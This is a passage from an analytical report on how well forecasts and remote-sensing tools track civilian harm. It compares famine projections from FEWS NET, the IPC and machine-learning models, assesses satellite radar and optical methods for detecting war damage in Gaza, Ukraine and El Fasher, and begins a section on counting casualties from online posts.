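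CAST forecasts attacks on civilians separately, but it counts events, so killing one farmer and killing 200 villagers each add one. It puts shelling and air strikes, which often kill civilians, in a different category, so an agency that uses only the figure for attacks on civilians would miss them. The Early Warning Project's target, mass killing, is closest to an atrocity, but it requires at least 1,000 deaths and an intention to target a group. A year in which soldiers killed 300 people in a minority region would not count.

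An agency that wants to protect civilians should therefore ask for the system's score on attacks against them, separately from its score on war deaths. Researchers can provide this, as HydraNet's author did by reporting results for each of the three types of violence. If a provider has only tested its system on battle deaths, the agency can score past forecasts against UCDP's records of deliberate attacks on civilians, and check whether the places with the highest forecasts were where most of those attacks took place.

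## The accuracy of famine warnings

FEWS NET has projected hunger for decades, so famine warnings have a longer public record than most conflict forecasts. In the main tests, analysts projected the correct IPC phase in 62% to 84% of cases. But an area often stays in the same phase from one assessment to the next. In one of these tests, always forecasting "no change" was right 76% of the time, compared with 78% for the analysts. Analysts and machine models both do worst at the start of a crisis and in the most severe crises, when a correct warning matters most.

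### How analysts project a phase

Every February, June and October, FEWS NET publishes an eight-month outlook. According to Seyffer and colleagues, it contains an assessment of current conditions, a near-term projection for about four months, and a medium-term projection for the four months after that.

The analysts use assumptions about income and prices to assign a phase. Suppose a herding family sells two goats a month to buy maize. If a drought cuts the price of goats by a third and doubles the price of maize, two goats will buy only a third as much. The analysts then judge whether the family could make up the difference by selling more animals or finding work, and how many families are in the same position. Rainfall forecasts and market models help them estimate prices, but they need field visits, local contacts and reports from aid groups to judge how families will respond.

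FEWS NET publishes the phase it considers most likely, without a probability. A reader can't tell a near-certain Phase 3 from a close call between Phases 2 and 3, and an evaluator can't check calibration.

IPC groups make their projections in the same meetings where they classify current hunger, by agreeing on whether conditions will improve or worsen over the coming season. FEWS NET's analysts focus more on forecasting the causes of hunger, such as rain, prices and fighting, and can publish without a formal agreement with partners.

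### What the tests counted as correct

Backer and Billing (2021) ran the widest test of FEWS NET's projections. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (Bertetti and colleagues, 2024) summarises that study and reports its own test. Seyffer and colleagues tested both FEWS NET and the IPC, but only in Somalia.

| Test | Places and years | Projection tested | Unit compared | Right phase |
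|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backer and Billing | 25 African countries, 2009–20 | FEWS NET, medium term | Squares of half a degree | 84% |
| Bertetti and colleagues | 24 African countries and Yemen, from 2016 | FEWS NET, near term | Administrative areas divided by livelihood | 78% |
| Seyffer and colleagues | Somalia, 2017–25 | FEWS NET, medium term | Main phase in each district | 62% |
| Seyffer and colleagues | Somalia, 2017–25 | IPC, mostly 2–5 months ahead | Main phase in each district | 65% |

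In all four rows, the researchers counted a projection as correct only if it matched the phase that the same organisation later assigned. They were therefore comparing analysts' projections with analysts' later judgements, and IPC analysts tend to undercount people in crisis.

The figures are not comparable. If a large herding zone covers 40 squares, Backer and Billing count it 40 times, while Bertetti and colleagues count it once for each administrative area it crosses. The mix of countries affects the figures even more. Bertetti and colleagues found that FEWS NET was right about 92% of the time in Uganda and Cameroon, but only 57% in Somalia and 60% in South Sudan. Uganda is in Phase 1 most of the time, so projecting Phase 1 there is usually correct.

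Even the two scores for Somalia come from different tests. Seyffer and colleagues compared each FEWS NET projection with an assessment from the first month of the period it covered, but compared each IPC projection with one from the month after its period ended, because the IPC's schedule rarely allowed anything else. FEWS NET's score comes from 24 comparisons across the country's districts and the IPC's from 12, so a gap of three points is no reason to prefer the IPC.

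Backer and Billing also found that accuracy fell sharply in severe crises, which the overall scores do not show. In Somalia, fewer than half of each organisation's Phase 3 projections were right, and the same was true of Phase 4.

### What "no change" would have scored

Bertetti and colleagues compared FEWS NET with three simple rules. Repeating the last phase was right 76% of the time, taking the worse of the last two phases 74%, and repeating the phase from the same season a year earlier 67%.

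FEWS NET's two-point lead over a forecast of no change may understate what its analysts add. The phase stayed the same in about 76% of cases and changed in the other 24%. If the analysts correctly projected half of the changes, or 12% of all cases, they would need to be right in another 66% of cases to reach 78% overall. They would then have wrongly projected a change in about one in eight of the stable cases. Many agencies would accept those false alarms in return for catching half the changes. Evaluators should ask for accuracy on changed and unchanged cases separately.

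*Predicting food crises using news streams* (Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger, 2023) comes closer to measuring this. It counts a food crisis outbreak when a district rises to Phase 3 or worse and stays there for at least two assessments. FEWS NET's projections caught 51% of these outbreaks, while a forecast of "no change" would have caught none. Its outbreak warnings were right 71% of the time.

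When the Somali projections were wrong, they were usually too severe. FEWS NET projected too severe a phase in 26.6% of cases and too mild a phase in 11.6%, compared with 22.0% and 13.6% for the IPC. The largest errors came towards the end of droughts or just after them, when analysts expected the effects to last longer than they did. Similarly, in the summer of 2020, FEWS NET projected Phase 4 in parts of Yemen and Sudan because of the pandemic, but later assessments did not find it.

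Some of these errors may come from warnings that worked. If a projection of Phase 4 prompts food aid and the area stays in Phase 3, the test counts the projection as wrong. FEWS NET's maps mark areas that would probably be one phase worse without aid, so an evaluator can score those areas separately.

### What HungerMap and IFPRI's model add

HungerMap Live's original models are boosted trees that estimate the share of people who are not eating enough and the share who are cutting back on food to cope. Their inputs include conflict deaths, prices, rainfall, vegetation, national income and the last survey result.

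WFP tested its model's estimates on the newest two months of its survey data. The model explained 81% of the variation between areas in insufficient food consumption, while the last survey alone explained 51%. National income and undernourishment together explained 66%, although neither measure shows what has changed in a district this year. In a comparison with phone surveys from August and September 2021, about 44% of the estimates were within five percentage points of the survey. In about 8% of cases, the model put the share of people not eating enough below 40% when the survey put it above 40%. These results do not cover the projections that WFP added in April 2026.

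The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) has a model that predicts whether an area will be in IPC Phase 3 (crisis) or worse. It uses more than 100 indicators of weather, prices, infrastructure and conflict, and learns from past IPC phases. CGIAR's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* reports that Yanyan Liu, who leads the work, told the news site Devex that the model identified 94.1% of the cases that the IPC put in Phase 3 or worse (its recall). Of the crises the model predicted, 77.5% came true within 3 to 12 months (its precision). How good these figures are depends on how many areas were in crisis. If 75% were, an alarm for every area would have had 100% recall and 75% precision.

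IFPRI's newer results are lower. Food Security Portal's *Predicting Food Crisis*, last updated in July 2026, reports a test in 52 countries, with 2025 data held back from training. For current conditions, recall was 92.9% and precision was 61%. For three months ahead, recall was 87.4% and precision was about 70%. It also gives an accuracy of 55% for current conditions, which can't come from the same yes-or-no test, because any test with that recall and precision would be right at least 58% of the time. The 55% may be the share of areas placed in exactly the right phase.

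The researchers highlight a stable F₂ score of 0.83 to 0.84. F₂ combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall, so models that raise many alarms can score well. If half the areas were in crisis, an alarm for every area would score 0.83. The website doesn't give the share of areas in crisis, but half is plausible. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) found about that share in a typical test period for IPC data. If half the areas were in crisis, the model's estimates of current conditions would also have raised alarms in about 59% of the areas that were not. The estimates might help decide where to send survey teams, but they would be a poor way to ration food.

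### The 46% gain from news

Balashankar and colleagues searched 11.2 million English-language news articles for words that journalists and scholars connect with hunger, such as "floods" and "pests". They kept 167 terms whose frequency in news about a district helped predict its next FEWS NET phase. A random forest then combined the terms with earlier phases and standard data on conflict, prices, rainfall and vegetation.

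The researchers set each model's thresholds so that 80% of its alarms were correct. Of the 1,852 outbreaks in the test periods, the model without news caught 1,145 (62% recall), and the model that used both news and standard data caught 1,677 (91% recall), which is 46% more. *Reading between the lines*, by Balashankar, Zimmer and colleagues, describes this as "46% higher accuracy compared to existing systems", up to 12 months ahead. However, the comparison was with the researchers' own model without news, on forecasts three months ahead.

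The result may be overstated for two reasons. The researchers appear to have chosen the thresholds from the test results, whereas FEWS NET's analysts could not adjust their projections afterwards. The published rule for predicting an outbreak in one quarter also needs the forecast for the next quarter, which, by the paper's formula, uses FEWS NET's phase for the outbreak quarter itself. If the researchers applied the rule this way, the model could drop false alarms once FEWS NET had shown that no crisis began. Every model in the study would have had the same help, so news may still have improved the forecasts, but the comparison with FEWS NET would be unfair.

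The study's error figures are also hard to compare with those from other evaluations. It reports a root mean squared error of 0.19 for FEWS NET's projections. If 16% of projections were off by one phase and the rest were correct, the error on the five-phase scale would be 0.4, so the researchers probably used another scale.

News sometimes gave an earlier signal than standard data. In Yambio, South Sudan, reports of pests peaked in September 2016 as the fall armyworm destroyed crops, five months before the county moved from Phase 2 to Phase 3. The satellite vegetation index peaked only about a month before the change. But the forecasts were more accurate where there was more news. Removing the ten largest news sources, which published 38% of all articles, raised the model's error by 39%. A government that closes newspapers would therefore make the forecasts less accurate as well as hide the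 crisis.

### Predicting the start of a crisis

Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues, in *Predicting Food-Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning* (2024), trained a boosted-tree model on data from Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia for 2009 to 2019 and tested it on 2019 to 2022. They counted a crisis as starting when an area moved into Phase 3 or worse, and gave no credit for an alarm that came one assessment too early.

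Three months ahead, the model predicted 20% of the 96 onsets in herding areas, between 20% and 50% of the 22 in areas that combine herding and crops, and none of the 35 in crop-farming areas. FEWS NET did about as well in the herding and mixed areas, with more false alarms. It did much better in crop-farming areas, possibly because it had harvest information and seasonal forecasts that the model lacked.

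The model raised alarms in only about 5% of cases without an onset, but there were many such cases. With 82 herding areas and about ten assessments, that would mean roughly 35 false alarms and 19 hits, so about one in three alarms would be correct.

The model's worst miss was the hunger crisis in Tigray. ACLED recorded the outbreak of war there in November 2020, three months before FEWS NET's phases showed the crisis, but the model did not predict it. No conflict in its training data had been as large, and some violent events in the data, such as the 2017 bombings in Mogadishu, had been followed by a fall in hunger.

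Machefer and colleagues ran a much wider test, using data from 80 countries between 2007 and 2024. Their models predicted Phase 3 or worse reasonably well up to nine months ahead. They could not reliably predict Phase 4 or worse, or whether hunger would worsen, because such cases were too rare, making up less than 5% of the total in half of the test periods.

The researchers compared their models with "no change" on the Brier score, and their best model scored clearly better. They acknowledge that this comparison favours the models, because "no change" predicts each outcome with complete certainty. If "no change" is right 80% of the time, its Brier score is 0.20, but a forecast that always gave "no change" an 80% probability would get a better score of 0.16 without using any more information. A second model, limited to the same incomplete data, did not significantly beat "no change" on FEWS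 NET's phases across all areas, although it did in places where the phase had changed at least once.

The area under a model's precision-recall curve also depends on how common crises are in the data. In Afghanistan, a model scored 0.963 on IPC data and 0.404 on FEWS NET data. But crises made up 90.7% of the IPC cases and 29.3% of the FEWS NET cases, so random guessing would have scored about 0.91 and 0.29. The model therefore beat random guessing by more points on the FEWS NET data, despite its lower score.

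Machefer and colleagues also tested whether the inputs that help most with prediction cause hunger. The level of food prices was the best predictor worldwide, but it had no detectable effect on the chance of crisis three months later. Surges in conflict were among the weakest predictors, yet a surge in UCDP's event counts raised the chance of crisis by an estimated 4.9 percentage points. The estimates could change if the researchers missed an important factor. Still, a model's most important inputs aren't necessarily the problems an agency should fix.

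### The famines in Gaza and Sudan

In 2025 the IPC confirmed famine in parts of Gaza and Sudan, after warnings in both places. Analysts made those warnings by consensus. Before the IPC declares a famine, the Famine Review Committee, a small panel of independent experts, checks the evidence.

In Gaza, the IPC warned on 12 May 2025 of a risk of famine across the whole territory by the end of September, and projected that 470,000 people would be in Phase 5. On 29 July it issued an alert that the worst-case scenario was already unfolding. On 22 August it confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. Records of deaths from hunger and disease were incomplete, so the IPC relied on surveys of food consumption, measurements of children's arms and the available evidence on deaths.

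An earlier warning for Gaza is harder to score. In March 2024 the IPC projected famine in the north by May. In June the panel found that the evidence did not show a famine and noted that more food had entered the north since the warning. An exact-phase test would count this as a false alarm, even if the warning helped bring in the food. FEWS NET issued its own famine warning for the north in December 2024 and withdrew it after criticism from the US ambassador to Israel.

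In Sudan, the IPC projected on 24 December 2024 that famine would spread to five more areas of North Darfur by May 2025. One was El Fasher, a city under siege by the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the army. On 3 November 2025, about a week after the group captured El Fasher, the IPC confirmed famine there and in Kadugli, South Kordofan, based on evidence up to September. The IPC had correctly projected famine in El Fasher more than ten months before confirming it, but the siege kept survey teams out, so it is not known whether famine had begun by May.

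The machine learning models have no comparable record. They cannot yet forecast Phase 4 reliably, and there have been far too few famines to train or test a model on Phase 5. Machefer and colleagues found that the influence of conflict on their model's predictions for Palestine rose by 79% in October 2023, but the war had already started by then, and the model was predicting Phase 3, not famine.

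New famine warnings for Sudan still depend heavily on field surveys. In October 2026, IPC's *SUDAN* (2026) reported critical levels of malnutrition across much of Darfur, based on surveys conducted since January. In two camps in South Darfur, 38% and 30.8% of children were acutely malnourished, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Both figures are above the 30% famine threshold, but a famine finding also needs evidence on food and deaths. In November, UN agencies warned that 13 areas of North Darfur and South Kordofan were at risk of famine through January 2027 under a "reasonable worst-case scenario", according to Inquisitr's *UN food agencies warn hunger will worsen in 16 hotspots* (2026).

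That phrase describes what could plausibly happen, not what analysts consider most likely. The warning could still have been reasonable if famine occurs in none of the 13 areas, and may have been too weak if it occurs in all of them. An evaluator could judge it only if it came with probabilities. *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) describes an automated system that publishes such probabilities every week for 43 countries, including the chance of famine within 90 days. But Pedersen set the model's initial weights by hand and checked it only on four past emergencies, all of which it placed in its highest risk group. Because the test included only emergencies, it couldn't reveal false alarms. Pedersen has promised to score every forecast publicly, which will provide the first real evidence of the system's accuracy.

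### The dispute over replacing analysts

Few people who build these models say they want to replace analysts. Liu describes IFPRI's model as complementary, and Balashankar and colleagues say the same of theirs. The pressure to replace analysts comes mainly from budget cuts. The practical disputes are over whether to publish model forecasts that no analyst has reviewed and whether to keep paying for the field data the models use.

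The case for cheaper, wider coverage is that the present system relies on expensive, infrequent surveys, on prices that governments stop publishing during wars, and on expert judgement that can be slow or biased. Balashankar and colleagues note that forecasts made a few months before early 2020 greatly underestimated the pandemic's effect on hunger in East Africa. With support from Google's charitable arm, they are building a system to publish weekly, district-level forecasts for 78 low-income countries. Analysts could not visit so many districts every week on any likely budget.

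The argument is strongest where no analysts work, since the choice there is between an imperfect estimate and none. Machefer and colleagues give it some support. When they withheld an area's last known phase from the models that could handle missing data, performance fell by no more than seven percentage points on any measure. But they could test this only in areas that had assessments. Areas without assessments may have more fighting, less news and worse price data, all of which make prediction harder.

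Claims of wide coverage need the same checks as accuracy scores. Food Tank's *Seeing the signs* (2025) describes a model used in Somalia and Yemen that captured past crisis conditions with "about 80 percent accuracy", and plans to extend it to 15 countries by 2026. So much of Yemen has been in crisis for so long that predicting a crisis in every district might be just as accurate there.

Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues (2026) argue for caution in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security*, a commentary published in *Nature Food* in August. They support wider use of AI for satellite images, crop forecasts and searches of old reports, but only selectively and under expert oversight. According to the University of Maryland, where Anderson works, they argue that models struggle with new kinds of threat, conflicting reports and data that armed groups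 have manipulated. Several co-authors work for FEWS NET, but two others, Liu and Machefer, build competing models.

Their main example comes from East Africa in 2022, when some households were in the most severe phase of hunger but the representative survey data did not show it. Analysts knew the weaknesses of the hunger scale in those surveys, so they also considered debts, livestock sales and how thin the animals were. Anderson believes that without the analysts the crisis would have come to light much later. Nobody ran a model alongside them to check, but Busker and colleagues' model consistently underestimated Phase 4 in the same region and period, which fits this view.

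In Button's article, Dave English, a FEWS NET engineer and another of the authors, gave the example of satellites missing cattle that were under trees at noon. This is a good reason to have people who know herding design and check the system. It is weaker evidence that people must make every forecast, because once someone has noticed the problem, engineers can use images from another time of day or stop using the cattle count.

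Conflict is hard for analysts to forecast too, and Bertetti and colleagues attribute most of FEWS NET's poor accuracy in South Sudan to sudden violence. The two studies that compared models with analysts disagree. Balashankar and colleagues found that all their models beat FEWS NET, while Busker and colleagues found that theirs at best matched the analysts. An agency could settle the question for its own countries by testing models and analysts live for two or three years and scoring both alongside a forecast of "no change".

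For now, the commentary recommends that independent auditors accredit the models and that developers keep a record of each version. WorldPop's *Experts call for "human-in-the-loop" AI to safeguard global food security* adds that AI should not produce forecasts without human review. A strict version of that rule would stop automated weekly forecasts in the countries that have no analysts to review them. An agency could publish those forecasts with a clear label and a score, and bar their use for releasing large sums.

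An AI system for famine warning would still need field data. Constenla-Villoslada, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *High-frequency monitoring enables machine learning–based forecasting of acute child malnutrition*, note that models based on remote data have so far shown little skill at predicting child malnutrition in local populations. They propose to keep retraining the model on frequent measurements of children. Similarly, when WFP built HungerMap's estimates, it planned for staff to respond to worsening estimates by running a quick survey by phone or in person and asking analysts in the country to investigate. A false alarm would then lead to one survey, and its results could be used to check and retrain the model.

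## Detecting attacks and destruction from satellites

Fighting often prevents damage surveys on the ground, and satellite images may then be the only record available. They can show which parts of a city were heavily damaged, and roughly when. They are much less reliable for finding a few damaged buildings in a quiet town, and they can't show how many people died.

### Comparing optical images

Optical satellite images are photographs taken from orbit, and the sharpest commercial ones show details as small as 30 to 50 centimetres, enough to see a hole in a roof. UNOSAT's analysts grade building damage in these images by eye, using four categories that Scher and Van Den Hoek (2025) describe in *Active InSAR monitoring of building damage in Gaza during the Israel-Hamas War*. "Destroyed" means that at least half the building has collapsed. "Severe" means that the whole roof or part of the structure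 has visibly fallen, and "moderate" means a damaged roof with large debris around it. "Possible" covers small traces of debris, uncertain cases and buildings surrounded by damaged ones.

The choice of damage categories greatly affects the total. When UNOSAT added a "possible" category to its Gaza surveys in April 2024, the number of buildings labelled as damaged rose by 39% in a month. In July 2025, UNOSAT counted 192,812 damaged structures, about 78% of all structures in Gaza. Without the 31,429 "possible" cases, the share would have been about 65%.

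This work is slow. UNOSAT usually published its Gaza surveys about a month after the satellite took the images. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that even the European Union's rapid mapping service, which covers disasters within hours, still relies largely on people reading images.

### Measuring radar echoes

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud because they measure the echoes of their own microwave pulses. *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (Ballinger, 2024) describes a method that works much like Bellingcat's radar tool, looking for an unusual, lasting change in echo strength at each spot.

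Other methods use coherence, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely two radar images of the same place match. A standing building returns nearly the same pattern each time, and a collapsed one does not. Racek, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war*, use it in five steps:

1. Take radar images from the free Sentinel-1 satellites every 12 days and line them up.
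2. Calculate the coherence between each image and the next, for every spot on the map.
3. Fit a trend to the changes in coherence at each spot, to allow for gradual shifts such as the weather.
4. When coherence drops, work out how likely a drop that large would be if it were only the usual noise there.
5. Combine the results for all the spots in a building, and mark the building as destroyed if noise is a very unlikely explanation.

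Optical and radar images have different weaknesses.

| Problem | Optical images | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Damage under an intact roof or to a side wall | Analysts often miss it | The satellite looks from the side and can sometimes detect it |
| A small strike or a small building | Visible if it marks the roof or leaves debris | Often too small, since one measurement covers 10 to 40 metres |
| Cloud or darkness | Blocks the view | Little effect |
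| Trees, farmland and scattered houses | Little effect | The echo varies too much to judge |
| More damage to a building already hit | Visible | Missed by methods that record only the first change |
| Building work and repairs | Analysts can usually recognise them | Can look like destruction |

Infrequent satellite passes are less of a problem for detecting collapsed buildings, which will still be there at the next pass, than for detecting bodies or burned vehicles, which someone may have removed. But they make it harder to tell when a building was damaged. After one of the two Sentinel-1 satellites failed in December 2021, the other could repeat the same view only every 12 days, although overlapping orbits gave roughly weekly coverage of Gaza. That was enough for Scher and Van Den Hoek to detect a 78% fall in the rate of new damage around the November 2023 ceasefire, compared with the first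 six weeks of the war.

### Accuracy in Gaza and Ukraine

Most tests treat UNOSAT's damage labels as correct, although nobody has checked them on the ground. In one check after an earthquake, this kind of satellite mapping missed 26.8% of the damage. Some of a radar method's "false alarms" may therefore be real damage that the analysts could not see.

All the methods below use free Sentinel-1 data. In *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine*, Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest on four areas and tested it on 14 others. The scores for individual cities come from *Pixel-Wise T-Test*, the PyPI download page for Ballinger's software.

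| Test | Precision | Recall | Undamaged cases in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Van Den Hoek, Gaza | 99% | 75% | The same places before the war |
| Dietrich and colleagues, 14 areas of Ukraine | 67% | 85% | The same places before the invasion |
| The same, with a stricter threshold | 90% | 47% | The same places before the invasion |
| Ballinger's method on PyPI, Gaza | 70% | 88% | Buildings that UNOSAT did not mark |
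| The same, Kharkiv | 30% | 28% | Buildings that UNOSAT did not mark |
| The same, Melitopol | 2% | 5% | Buildings that UNOSAT did not mark |

The precision in the first row is calculated from the published error rates, assuming equal numbers of damaged and undamaged cases, as in the test. Scher and Van Den Hoek claim in their abstract that the method detected 92.5% of UNOSAT's damage labels, but that figure is the overall agreement, which also counts undamaged cases. The method detected 86.2% of damage labels in areas where radar works well and 74.8% of all damage labels. About 14% of Gaza's buildings were in areas where the radar echo varied too much for monitoring.

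How a study measures false alarms matters as much as the scores it reports. Scher and Van Den Hoek found a false-alarm rate of only 1.2%, but they measured it on images from before the war. Ballinger compared damaged and undamaged buildings in the same bombed city, and his published scores for Gaza imply that the method flagged about 37% of the undamaged building area. His 2024 paper found that the typical false alarm was 31 metres from a damaged building, while the typical building correctly left unmarked was 175 metres from one. The radar measurements may have been too coarse to separate neighbouring buildings, or the blast may have damaged walls that UNOSAT's analysts could not see. A test on pre-war images can't reveal this problem, because no buildings nearby had been bombed. An evaluator should ask for the false-alarm rate among intact buildings during the war.

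Deep-learning estimates also differ widely from UNOSAT's. *Time-series satellite remote sensing reveals gradually increasing war damage* found 168,170 damaged buildings in Gaza on 2 March 2024. UNOSAT counted 123,857 in images taken two days earlier. Much of the gap was in "severe" damage, which the study found in 53,975 buildings and UNOSAT in 15,926. The study also described all 168,170 buildings as uninhabitable, which is hard to believe because it classed 35,870 of them as only slightly damaged.

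### Moving a model to another city

A deep-learning model trained to detect damage in one city can fail in another. Ballinger cites a 2021 study by Hannes Mueller and others, who trained a model on high-resolution images of Syrian cities. When they trained and tested it on Raqqa, the area under its ROC curve was 0.87. A version trained only on Aleppo scored 0.58 in Raqqa, where guessing would score 0.50. Ballinger's method, which needs no training on labelled images, scored 0.77 there. In 2026, Cioppa and colleagues still listed performance in unfamiliar regions and events as an unsolved problem. Good results on Gaza data, such as those in *Changes in Gaza* (2025), are therefore weak evidence that a method will work in a future war.

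Methods that need no training can also lose accuracy in a new place, because someone has to choose the detection threshold. Racek and colleagues set theirs using the 2020 explosion in Beirut's harbour, where it detected 95.5% of the destroyed buildings. In central Mariupol, the same threshold detected 43.0%, with a precision of 79.5%. Resetting it using labels from Mariupol raised the share detected to 62.4% but lowered precision to 68.7%. The harbour's large buildings had probably made the first test too easy, and the Mariupol test had only 93 labelled buildings.

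Dietrich and colleagues tested their method on towns it had not been trained on, but all were in Ukraine and in the same war. Ballinger's cities were in Ukraine, Gaza, Syria and Iraq, so an agency working in Sudan would have little idea how either method performs there. It could find out by buying one high-resolution image that covers some randomly chosen neighbourhoods, including quiet ones, and having analysts label the buildings before they see the model's map. Racek and colleagues quote prices of $25 to $50 per square kilometre, so 20 square kilometres would cost $500 to $1,000.

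### Why false alarms inflate the total

Suppose a town has 10,000 buildings, of which 200 are damaged. A method with 80% recall finds 160 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 intact buildings, it adds 490 false detections. The map then marks 650 buildings as damaged, more than three times the true number, and only about a quarter of them are.

In a city where 6,000 of the 10,000 buildings are damaged, a method that detects 80% of damaged buildings and wrongly flags 5% of undamaged ones would find 4,800 damaged buildings and add 200 false detections. Its total of 5,000 would be a sixth too low, though 96% of the flagged buildings would be damaged.

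If the evaluator knows the method's recall and false-alarm rate, a formula can correct the total:

true share damaged = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the first town, this gives (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%, or 200 buildings, which is the correct number. But when damage is rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the evaluator assumed 5% and the real rate were 6%, the corrected total would be about 330, and if the real rate were 4%, it would be about 70.

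A false alarm rate of 5% is plausible. In Beirut, Racek and colleagues' method wrongly marked an average of 0.166% of buildings as destroyed in each 12-day period without an explosion. A year has about 30 such periods, so false alarms could reach 5% of buildings in a year if they fell on different buildings each time. Some of the false alarms in Beirut came from rebuilding after the blast, which also changes the radar echo. Racek and colleagues advise against using the method to find a few destroyed buildings among many.

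Ballinger's results for Ukraine show that where damage is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections, though they don't always. In Melitopol, UNOSAT marked 0.23% of buildings as damaged. The method's scores imply that it flagged only 2.5% of the undamaged building area there, yet more than 98% of the area it flagged was undamaged. In Bucha, where 1.6% of buildings were damaged, precision was 98%. These scores give large buildings more weight, which helps when a few of them account for most of the damage.

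National totals need particular care. Dietrich and colleagues estimated that the first two years of the invasion had damaged more than 400,000 buildings in Ukraine, about 2.7% of those larger than 50 square metres. In their test, the threshold used for this estimate wrongly flagged 2.7% of undamaged places. If that rate applied to the whole country, false alarms alone could account for the entire total. The real rate is probably lower, because the estimate excludes buildings that already looked damaged before the invasion and the flagged buildings are concentrated along the front line. The threshold also missed more than half of the damaged sites in the test, which would make the total too low. Checking the total's accuracy would require labels for a random sample of buildings, including some far from the front. Dietrich and colleagues recommend the map for an overview of where damage has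 spread, and say that it can't confirm damage to any single building.

### What analysts saw in El Fasher

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) took full control of El Fasher on 26 October 2025, and the Humanitarian Research Lab at the Yale School of Public Health published its first report on the takeover the next day. Sudan Tribune (2025) reported that the lab found objects consistent with human bodies and reddish discolouration of the ground, neither of which appeared in earlier satellite images. The lab combined the images with open-source material and concluded that RSF fighters had probably carried out targeted killings, including during house-to-house clearances.

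Over the following weeks, the lab gathered evidence by comparing successive images. Images from 1 to 3 November showed freshly dug pits and dark objects near a former children's hospital that the RSF was using as a detention site, according to Geeska's *Satellite images show possible mass killings, body disposal by RSF* (2025). JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan's El-Fasher* (2025) reported that by 28 November the lab had counted at least 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains. The lab assessed the clusters by their size, when they appeared and whether there was reddish ground nearby.

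The lab's conclusions rest on judging what an object is and whether it fits reports from the city, so people appear to have done most or all of this analysis. Software may help with parts of such work. For example, *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) covers automatic fire detection. A building-damage model would have been little use, because shootings leave buildings standing.

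The lab stated with a "high degree of confidence" that the RSF had carried out large-scale, systematic killings, according to Dabanga's *Yale lab 'confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher'*. Middle East Eye's *Sudan's RSF conducting campaign to cover up mass atrocities in el-Fasher* partly supports this, citing several local eyewitnesses who, like the lab, described the RSF's efforts to destroy evidence of the killings. But the 150 clusters do not give a death toll, because each may contain one body or many, and outsiders had little chance of examining the sites while the RSF controlled the city.

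Other findings rest on what the images did not show, which makes them easier to dispute. In late October the lab inferred that most of the city's 260,000 civilians were still there, but people could have left at night, in small groups or between satellite passes. The lab also found no new graves in one cemetery between 26 October and 28 November, after about 90 had appeared in the weeks before the takeover. Deaths could have continued without new graves there if few people were left in the neighbourhood, families were afraid to hold burials or the RSF was disposing of bodies elsewhere.

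An agency relying on such findings should ask how often the analysts report bodies where there are none. The lab could test this by mixing in images of towns where no killings took place, without telling the analysts which were which.

### Why destroyed buildings do not give a count of deaths

An image of a destroyed block of flats usually looks the same whether the building was full or empty. Many deaths in war come from gunfire, hunger or disease and leave no mark on buildings.

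Estimating deaths from a simple ratio of deaths to destroyed structures would be misleading in Gaza since the October 2025 ceasefire. By mid-2025 the war had killed more than 55,000 Palestinians and destroyed about 102,000 structures, or roughly one death for every two structures. The number of destroyed structures rose by another 9%, or about 11,000, after the ceasefire, according to Global Issues' *Gaza* (2026). The ratio would imply some 6,000 deaths from this destruction. But the UN agency for Palestinian refugees also received reports of demolitions in areas under Israeli military control, and demolished buildings may be empty. The share of structures with any damage rose only from 81% to 82%, so most of the newly destroyed ones had probably been damaged before. A method that records only the first damage, and not how severe it becomes, would have missed the change.

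Counts of the dead also lag far behind the destruction. DevelopmentAid's *Middle East* (2026) reported that in August 2026, Palestinians buried 50 people whose bodies had lain under the rubble for two years. A damage map can show where to search for bodies. It can also be combined with pre-war population figures, as on Ballinger's dashboards, to estimate how many people used to live in the destroyed areas. This estimate helps with planning shelter, but it doesn't show who was at home when the attacks happened.

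### When companies limit access to images

Commercial satellite companies often release free images after earthquakes and storms, but Dietrich and colleagues note that they typically don't for wars. Racek and colleagues estimate that one day of high-resolution coverage of Gaza would cost $9,125 to $18,250, and a series of 28 images up to $511,000. Few local groups or newsrooms could pay that much to check someone else's map.

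Even well-funded researchers cannot buy satellite images when companies restrict sales. Early in the Gaza war, researchers could not get timely optical images and turned to public radar data, according to Scientific American. This is partly why the press widely reported Scher and Van Den Hoek's early estimates. Commercial supply has remained uncertain. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet Labs, an American satellite company, had restored its imagery of the Middle East.

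Radar can only partly replace optical images. It can confirm that a district has suffered heavy damage, but it can't show whether a dark shape on the ground is a body. Claims about bodies, like those made about El Fasher, therefore depend on images from a few companies, and checking them or ruling out a fake requires the original files. Even where the images are available, UNOSAT does not publish the building outlines it uses, so nobody outside can fully explain why its totals differ from those of a radar map. An agency that publishes a damage map should give the provider, date and catalogue number of every image, along with its building outlines, so that another analyst can buy the same images and repeat the count.

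## Finding and counting civilian harm in online reports

Satellite images can show a collapsed house, but researchers need other evidence to learn who was inside. They often start with online posts by residents, medics, local journalists and officials. Official statements alone can mislead. Bellingcat's *The War You’re Not Allowed to See* (2026) identified several high-profile Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates where the authorities had played down the damage or had not acknowledged that a drone had hit its target.

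Casualty recorders turn such posts into records of incidents, each with a date, a place and a number of dead. A model can help at every step, but its errors at one step carry over into the next.

| Step | What a model can do | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Follow thousands of channels and save posts before anyone deletes them | Missing places where people use other platforms or have no signal |
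| Translate | Draft a translation in seconds | Turning injured people into dead ones |
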